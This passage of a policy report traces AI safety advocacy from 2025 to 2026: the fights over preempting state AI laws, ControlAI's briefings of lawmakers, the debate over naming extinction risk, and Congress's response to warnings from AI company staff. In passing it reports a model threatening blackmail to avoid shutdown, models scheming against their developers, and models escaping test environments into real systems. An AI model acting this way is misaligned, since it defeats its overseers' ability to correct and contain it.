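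Greene came closer to the catastrophic-risk argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction, found that almost nobody except the podcaster Joe Rogan had voiced that fear during the fight. Another exception was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a New York Times article in early June, he opposed the moratorium and described a test in which his company's own model had threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

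### Silence, reframing or low visibility

Transformer credits the safety groups Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and LawAI with much of the campaigning and coalition-building against the moratorium, and says Blackburn probably would not have changed her mind without them. ARI, which lobbies for AI safeguards, published its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) in June.

ARI's statement on the compromise is the clearest evidence of how these groups argued. ARI chose to name children's safety and the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. These were the two subjects that mattered most to Blackburn, the Tennessee senator whose vote ARI needed. This reframing was accurate, because the compromise's wording did threaten state laws on both. LawAI's analysis also showed her that the deal would not do what she wanted, and she could see this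 without accepting anyone else's view of AI. She told the Senate that there "were problems with the language", which is consistent with these arguments having persuaded her, though Bannon's calls may have mattered as much.

Strategic silence is harder to show. None of the groups has published a memo or an account of deciding to leave catastrophe out of its arguments. Lobbying disclosures don't settle the question either, because American lobbyists have to report the bills and subjects they work on but not the arguments they use. Mowshowitz presumes that fear of catastrophe had a large influence in the background, which is reasonable but only a presumption.

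The groups were not hiding what they cared about. Encode had co-sponsored both of Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills in California, which Senate aides could have found out. A few months after the vote, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns, acute harms and existential threats.

Press coverage also made the safety groups less visible. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* mentions "AI safety advocates" once, for their argument that the moratorium was a gift to companies avoiding accountability. Seventeen Republican governors defying their party's leaders were more newsworthy than a think tank's reading of a subsection. The evidence therefore supports the view that safety groups reframed their arguments in public and received little press attention. It is plausible that they also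 stayed silent deliberately, but nobody has documented this.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Within months, Republicans tried again to pass preemption. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for another bill to attach it to, one that Congress could not easily refuse to pass, and Republicans considered the annual defence bill. President Trump publicly demanded that they add preemption to that bill or pass it separately. Republicans dropped it from the defence bill in early December 2025.

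*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that ARI credited the block's defeat to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* names child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, AI safety advocates and the left as opponents. Transformer argues that they stayed united because Scalise and Cruz had again offered no serious federal standard in exchange for blocking state laws.

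On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that he had held back while Republicans looked for a suitable bill. It directed officials to list objectionable state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge in court, and it threatened the broadband funding of states that kept such laws. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted against them.

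The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child-safety laws. The exemption addressed the objection that had contributed most to the first moratorium's defeat, but it did not cover laws on catastrophic risk.

EPIC, a privacy group, has since opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws. In late November 2026 it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

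### Blocking a bill and passing one

For once, safety groups were defending existing policy, and Hojnacki and colleagues found that the side doing so usually wins in Washington. The moratorium's sponsors had unusual advantages, including a president of their own party and a bill their leaders badly wanted to pass, but the defenders' win was still the normal result.

The members of a blocking coalition also need to agree on very little. A dockers' union, a songwriter and a safety group worried about human extinction can all support deleting the same section for different reasons. If the safety group then proposes a bill requiring developers to test their models, the union and the songwriter gain nothing from it. Adding protections for jobs and voices might win their support, but it would also create new opponents.

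Mowshowitz concludes from this difference that people opposing a terrible bill can fairly raise every objection to it, including ones that aren't their main concern, but that people proposing a good bill should say why they really want it. One reader replied that the episode seemed to support the opposite lesson, that anyone who wants to pass a bill should fill it with things other people care about and build a giant coalition. The moratorium fight can't settle this disagreement, because nobody in it was trying to pass a safety law.

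Transformer's more specific prediction was that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks, would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this. The compromise she accepted on 29 June had no exemption for laws aimed at frontier developers, so even if it had worked as she intended, it would have blocked California and New York from enforcing theirs. She was willing to give up those laws until she learned that laws protecting children were also at risk.

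In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). These laws would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the draft offered a federal requirement that the leading developers be audited every six months.

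House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This is some evidence that the coalition will oppose even a narrower preemption. But the headline suggests that critics thought the draft would also freeze consumer protections, so they may have been defending those rather than laws on catastrophic risk.

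Safety groups were more direct this time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". With a federal standard now proposed, the groups had to say what it should prevent, which they had not needed to do when the only question was whether to delete a section.

Congress had still not barred state AI laws by early December 2026, although bills introduced after AI company staff issued warnings that September also contain preemption clauses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic victories in the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

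## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers and the dispute over speaking plainly

While American safety groups were fighting the moratorium with arguments about children and musicians, ControlAI, a small British non-profit, was telling legislators that AI could wipe out humanity. It campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Staffers and MPs who saw its campaign statement early on said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but 125 members of the UK's legislatures had signed it by May 2026.

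### How the briefings worked

Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, has published two accounts of it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she explains that she first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to members she had no connection with worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly and asked the people she met to suggest a colleague. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing gave members a rare chance to ask basic questions.

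The ControlAI adviser opens by quoting the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of signatories, which includes Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading labs. If she opened with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it to someone who had never met her. She then explains what worries the signatories. Developers train AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so they can't fully explain what the systems do. She also describes tests in which models schemed against their developers, and compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

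Some listeners suspect that the chief executives are advertising their products. She points to Hinton's resignation from Google and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

At the end she seeks support for a three-paragraph statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Its supporters ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

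García Martínez updated the figures in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The latest count comes from Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. It appears in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which a member who posts as lgonza wrote with a co-author.

| Date | Briefings in the UK | Support for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians, plus 8 meetings with staff only | 1 in 3 of the lawmakers briefed |
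| February 2026 | 140 first briefings: 126 with parliamentarians, 14 with staff only | More than 100 parliamentarians |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 parliamentarians; about 48.5% of those not already supporters when briefed |

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI, and some lawmakers the group had never briefed also signed. The supporters ControlAI lists include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

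The group has since taken the method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026. In Canada, a single employee briefed about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", but only 18 of them were members of Congress as of May 2026.

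### What the signatures can show

The signatures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They say much less about whether mentioning extinction works better than leaving it out.

Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore an invitation. Neither of García Martínez's accounts gives the number of invitations that went unanswered. At Westminster, 93 members had signed by May 2026, at most about 7% of the 650 MPs and more than 700 peers. Some of the rest might have met a group that wanted to discuss fraud or child safety but deleted a message about extinction, and the campaign would not know it had lost them.

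There is also no comparison group, because nobody has asked a separate group of members to sign a version of the statement without the warning in its first sentence. The Labour government had already promised binding regulation, so a milder statement might have attracted many more signatures, or far fewer if the warning was what made members pay attention.

The statement is also less blunt than the briefings. It attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and executives, and its own claim is about security. García Martínez reasonably treats a signature as acknowledging the concern about extinction, but a cautious member could sign without believing that extinction was likely.

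The 48.5% figure excludes people who signed without a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different parliamentarians, that rate would give only about 78 signatories, so nearly 50 of the 125 signed by some other route, such as email. The rise from one in three to almost one in two could mean that the pitch improved, or that the names already on the list reassured later members.

ControlAI supplied nearly all these figures, and Torchbearer isn't independent of it. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft, as the published assessment discloses. The assessment compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to recruit 246.

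ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law and secured the Climate Change Act three and a half years after its launch. But the Big Ask had the backing of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's supporters have so far produced debates and proposals, but no law.

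In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to make developing superintelligence a crime. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

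Nothing suggests that ministers would have passed a ban if its supporters had said less about extinction, so that refusal isn't evidence that speaking plainly backfired. It probably has more to do with whom ControlAI was meeting. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers, by Torchbearer's count, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI had won over backbenchers, who can't make the government find time for a bill.

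Other factors also pushed lawmakers the same way. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. In Washington, members of a congressional subcommittee voiced fears of "destruction" at an April 2026 roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office.

### The case for speaking plainly

In 2023 Mikhail Samin, an advocate who believes AI is likely to kill everyone, argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that rules adopted for other reasons won't address that danger. For example, a government could act because people can trick chatbots into helping with bioweapons. The companies would spend billions on blocking the tricks and removing dangerous biology from the training data. They would then be complying with the law while they kept building more capable systems, until one escaped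 control.

Before that, the advocates would have to return and ask for a much stronger law. Samin expected them to find officials who thought the problem was solved, companies that wanted to enjoy the profits, and legislators surprised to learn what the advocates had feared all along. He also worried that governments told about powerful hacking tools would want some for themselves.

The record since then partly supports him. The federal law that Trump ordered his advisers to draft would spare state child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk, so a campaign won by appealing to child safety may protect only children. The EU's AI Act is evidence against his view, because its final duties cover loss of control even though campaigners talked mostly about small firms and rights. California's SB 53 names loss of control but requires little that would prevent it, so stating the right reason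 for a rule doesn't guarantee that the rule will address it.

One of Samin's readers replied with a calculation. The reader assumed an 80% chance that AI develops slowly, in which case modest rules would avert disaster half the time, and that modest rules would be useless if AI developed fast. The reader also assumed that demanding drastic rules has a 5% chance of working either way. Modest rules then offer a 40% chance of survival (0.8 × 0.5), and drastic ones 5%. But the numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out Samin's main claim, that modest rules could make drastic ones harder to win later.

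Samin softened his position after talking to people in policy. He accepted that it might be fine for advocates to use other risks to get a meeting, as long as they then discussed extinction too, and he added a note that the post no longer fully represented his views.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-known argument for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks that if an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as shameful. He recalls a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

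Soares also argues that a mild proposal undermines a frightening message. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction and to demand rules with real force. He thought the bill seemed "fishy" because it more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, which nobody would propose if they expected everyone to die. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid.

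He understates the bill's scope, which went well beyond reporting and would have banned some releases. His evidence that politicians saw it as an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry is remarks by Ted Cruz and JD Vance, neither of whom had a vote in the California legislature. But he rightly acknowledges that the veto is consistent with both readings.

Soares's newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. Soares acknowledges that famous people mostly ignored his emails, that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. His friend was impressed but added that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked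 in 2023.

### The case for starting with something else

Most campaigners on the other side don't deny that extinction is possible, but they say it is a poor way to open with the public, because people act on harms that are close to home and that they can do something about. An extinction protest in London in February 2026, the largest its organisers had held, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Both sides also cite message tests on this question.

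These campaigners also expect a law passed to address one harm to be extended to others. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. The campaigners hope that testing, incident reporting and an independent regulator, once established to protect children, could be applied to frontier models. Samin predicts the opposite. The British example shows that such a law can be extended, but so far it has been extended to more online harms, not to catastrophic risk.

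Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different audiences in mind. At least one advocate of starting with everyday harms praises ControlAI's briefings and objects only to using the same message to build a mass movement. A legislator in a private meeting has 45 minutes to hear the argument and ask questions, an opportunity that someone reading a leaflet doesn't have.

Advocates who favor speaking plainly still choose their opening words carefully. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's guide that draws on ControlAI's lessons, recommends opening with who is concerned and warns against leading "with doom". It also tells volunteers not to change their message for each audience. The two camps therefore disagree less about what to say first than about whether advocates must mention extinction at all.

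### Honesty and the cost of being found out

People in this dispute often conflate two claims. The ethical claim is that an advocate who hides her main reason is being dishonest. The practical claim is that people will find out and stop trusting her. Either could be true without the other, since hiding the reason could be dishonest even if nobody found out.

The ethical claim is too strong as a general rule. An advocate who would want protection against cyberattacks even if extinction were impossible gives a real reason when she talks about cyberattacks. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) defends cooperation between people with different concerns. It borrows the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a practical measure while leaving their deeper disagreement unresolved. For example, researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about catastrophe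 could both support a testing rule. But the parties to such an agreement usually know that they disagree, while a legislator who has heard only one of an advocate's reasons doesn't know there is a disagreement.

An advocate who leads with a true reason other than her main one is not lying, but she is lying if she denies the main one when asked. The cases in between are harder to judge. Suppose she cares about cyberattacks only because a rule against them would slow AI down. Everything she says about cyberattacks on hospitals may be accurate, but she is using the attacks as a pretext. If she volunteers that cyberattacks are her "main concern", she is lying, even though nobody asked.

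An advocate's silence also matters more when the listener depends on her for information. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. They may reasonably assume that an expert briefing them on the dangers of AI has mentioned the worst one. So García Martínez's advice to tell lawmakers what one really believes is a sound default in private briefings, even if advocates have no duty to do so in every leaflet.

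There is less evidence for the practical claim. Samin imagined a newspaper exposing "Luddites" who had infiltrated political circles, and García Martínez warns that lawmakers will notice a message that changes from one audience to the next. A critic replied that politicians expect people to say whatever suits their side and wouldn't be shocked. The SB 1047 fight somewhat supports the warning, since opponents raised extinction even though Wiener tried to keep it out of the debate. But there is no sign that Marsha Blackburn or her allies felt cheated in 2025 when safety groups with well-known fears of catastrophe talked about Tennessee musicians.

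Those groups' views were easy to look up, which probably limited the damage if lawmakers discovered them. A senator who learns that an advocate has a further reason she didn't mention may not mind, but if she had told him she had no such reason, he would have good grounds to doubt everything else she said.

### Why joint silence is hard to keep

Even if silence were the best policy, it would only work if nearly everyone kept it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects them all. If each follows her own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best, because people misjudge the benefits by different amounts and the one who overestimates them most is the one who acts.

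If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of deciding to speak about extinction, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one speaks. With thirty groups, the chance that at least one speaks is about 96%. For ten groups to have a 90% chance of all staying silent, each could have only about a 1% chance of speaking.

Real groups don't decide independently, because they share funders and friends. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that anyone spoke would fall back to 10%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a group tempted to speak can treat the others' silence as evidence that speaking is a bad idea.

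Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Yet they concede that history doesn't clearly support it, as the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out. Their analysis also doesn't show that speaking about extinction is harmful. If speaking is useful, the same arithmetic means that a few bold groups will make up for the excessive caution of the rest.

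Hundreds of scientists and executives publicly warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, so a group that avoids the word "extinction" today can't keep the idea from legislators. They will hear about it from somebody else, possibly an opponent, and the group may gain little from its restraint and still look evasive.

### Relationships and drafts before a crisis

Some advocates think the choice of words matters less than what is ready when a disaster makes lawmakers want to act. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives three American examples:

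- **The 2008 financial crisis.** The bank rescue followed a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier.
- **The September 11 attacks.** Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.
- **The SolarWinds hack.** A federal commission had published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the hack became public in 2020. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on them.

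This is Kingdon's advice about policy windows, illustrated with three cases. As gabsherm acknowledges, the text in all three came from inside government or from people with close ties to it. An outside group can write an equally good draft that nobody reads. The cases are also all successes, so they don't show how many finished drafts went unused during a crisis.

gabsherm therefore puts as much weight on relationships as on documents. Congressional staff turn first to people they already trust, so advocates need to know the staff before the crisis and to have shown them a short proposal. They should also have explained the problem, because a frightening event doesn't interpret itself. If a model deceives its developers and a legislator has never heard why that might be dangerous, he may see only a faulty product.

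Plain speaking can be part of this preparation. When ControlAI began its briefings, US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to Torchbearer's assessment. In July 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI, he was among the House members behind a bipartisan bill that would let regulators slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous AI system. ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office. Lieu might have backed such a bill without signing the statement, but after the incident nobody had to explain to him why a shutdown power might be needed.

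## The September 2026 warnings from AI company staff

ControlAI took the extinction argument to lawmakers one office at a time, while Jacob Coxon's resignation announcement reached nearly all of them at once. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. By the end of the month, Congress had passed no legislation in response, and President Trump had signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

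### Three resignations

Others had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Warning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | The labs are "gambling with our lives" |
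| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many views, and the three figures cover different lengths of time. The gap between the figures is far too large for these factors to explain.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and doubts that the argument made the difference. That seems wrong, because Leike was complaining about one company's priorities, while Coxon said that AI might kill everyone and roughly when. Sharma's letter said the danger came "not just" from AI but from a series of connected crises. A footnote, which Gizmodo noted with some amusement, called them a "poly-crisis" and cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism.

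He also accused senior people in the industry of toning down their public remarks "to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private. This is close to accusing them of strategic silence, although he didn't say they were doing it to help a law pass. He thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was real but inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

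### Why Coxon's post spread

Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", a line that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) helped to spread. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Because Hubinger still leads a team at Anthropic, the company can't dismiss him as disgruntled as easily as it could a former employee.

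Coxon had also given up money. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he left two months before his shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. ControlAI's advisers often encounter the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, which Coxon was unusually well placed to answer.

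The summer's accidents had made people more willing to believe him. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in Washington's policy debate back to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities. He saw the change most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks.

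Lichtenberg puts most weight on anger about the data centres that AI companies need. In three sets of polls, American opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

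These people already distrusted the companies, which must have helped. But a voter who is angry about her electricity bill doesn't necessarily believe that AI will kill her. In Congress, data centres also competed with the warnings for attention. The one AI-related bill House leaders scheduled for the following week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was about who pays for data centres' power. Schattschneider had warned that a larger conflict can displace a smaller one, and the House spent its last days before the election on electricity prices.

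An earlier episode shows that the accidents and the unpopularity of data centres were not enough on their own to move Congress. In July, Lichtenberg recounts, an open letter urged Washington to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, who were far more senior than Coxon. The letter followed an OpenAI escape, and data centres were already unpopular, but Congress did not react as it did in September. Most obviously, Coxon added a plainer claim and a personal sacrifice.

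He may also have been lucky. A small accident, such as which large account shares a post first, can decide which warning spreads. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term availability cascade for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. A congressman who sees thirty colleagues demand urgent action may join them without weighing the danger himself, and his statement then adds to the pressure on other members.

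Lichtenberg rightly stresses that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence either way about extinction. But if there was a cascade, the agreement in Congress was probably shallower than it looked. What happened next is consistent with shallow agreement, but also with legislators who were sincerely worried and had not settled on a plan.

### Eight days in Congress

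On 11 September the House had only four more days in session before the November election, followed by a six-week recess, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the fight to bar state AI laws a year earlier, called the risk "scary as hell".

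Most of those calling for action were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. Many of the Democrats were already talking about 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

Senators from both parties had been negotiating a safety bill before Coxon resigned. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. Gold's headline a day later was *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Rozen (2026), for *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the negotiators wanted companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against causing harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override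 state AI laws.

OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, many Democrats and the safety groups feared the talks would leave the industry policing itself.

Five proposals with named sponsors were in play by the middle of the month.

| Sponsors | Main provision | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
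| Senators Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Duty to guard against catastrophic risks, under federal oversight | Text unpublished; no agreement between the parties |
| Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | FRONTIER Act: public safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Introduced in July; no vote planned |
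| Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | "Kill switch" in powerful models; Homeland Security could order shutdowns | Introduced in July; no vote planned |
| Senator Kennedy (R) | "Kill switch" under the companies' own control | Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent |

So Congress had plenty of drafts. The Thune–Klobuchar bill built on one that the pair had got through committee in the previous Congress. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. They spent seven weeks revising it and narrowed its preemption of state laws, and one sponsor said they were "in a race against the clock", according to Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which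 is rare for a bill of this kind. Safety groups still objected to the preemption, and ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

In Herweg and colleagues' terms, Coxon's post opened the agenda window wide, but the decision window stayed almost shut because sponsors lacked a majority for any single bill.

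Solender (2026) first reported the Hawley–Blumenthal letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The letter shows what the two senators thought would persuade their leaders. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to the country's computer networks. Their bill covers loss of control, but in the passages Solender quotes, they base their argument on events that had already happened.

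Solender also found the clearest example of the harm that blunt warnings are supposed to do. A ranking member, the senior Democrat on a House committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker spoke anonymously, so had little reason to posture. Coxon lost credibility with this lawmaker, but there is no evidence that he lost a vote. The lawmaker still agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save the member's own staff from having to study the subject.

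### What the safety groups asked for

On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, told senators that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories wanted three things in any federal law:

- binding safety standards that the government sets, rather than the companies
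- mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models
- freedom for states to go further than the federal rules

ARI and Encode had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium with arguments about children and musicians. Now both put existential risk in the second paragraph and child safety near the end, among "other important measures". Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children, also signed, as did Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

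The warnings probably made this easier, since a consumer group risks less when it repeats what Anthropic's own staff have just said in public. These groups were also now asking for a safety law, so they had to say what it should prevent.

### The "hoax" response

On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and that companies wanting to slow down could do it themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters, as reported in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

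Trump had gone much further the day before. In a series of posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes this as rewriting a long technical debate in the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement, with a conspiracy, traitors and Trump himself at the centre. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already been talking about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. As the warnings spread, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election.

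Not all Republican senators followed. John Thune, the majority leader, complained that some people always imagine the worst case, but when reporters asked about an existential threat, he said of frontier models that "[g]uardrails there make sense to me", according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax". Hawley kept asking for his vote. A week after Coxon's post, the party was divided, although several senators said their weekly policy lunch had barely touched on AI.

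The administration's conduct also differed from the president's posts. Hawley said that officials were already testing advanced models informally and that he wanted to formalize the practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration was in effect approving models before release.

A party split among politicians doesn't show that voters split too. Trump's posts could have made Republican voters less worried, since voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from leaders they trust. To show this, a pollster would need to have asked supporters of both parties the same question before 8 September and after 14 September. The polls on data centres measure opinion on a different issue, and the swing they found came six months too early. A poll that Transformer published in early December found that voters want the next president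 to back an AI slowdown, but many of them may already have wanted one in August.

The same caution applies to awareness and salience. The view count on Coxon's post shows that it reached a very large number of screens, but not that anyone believed him or would change their vote because of it.

### The White House accord

On 15 September Johnson had also said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI executives to the White House. They came on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. It describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

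1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

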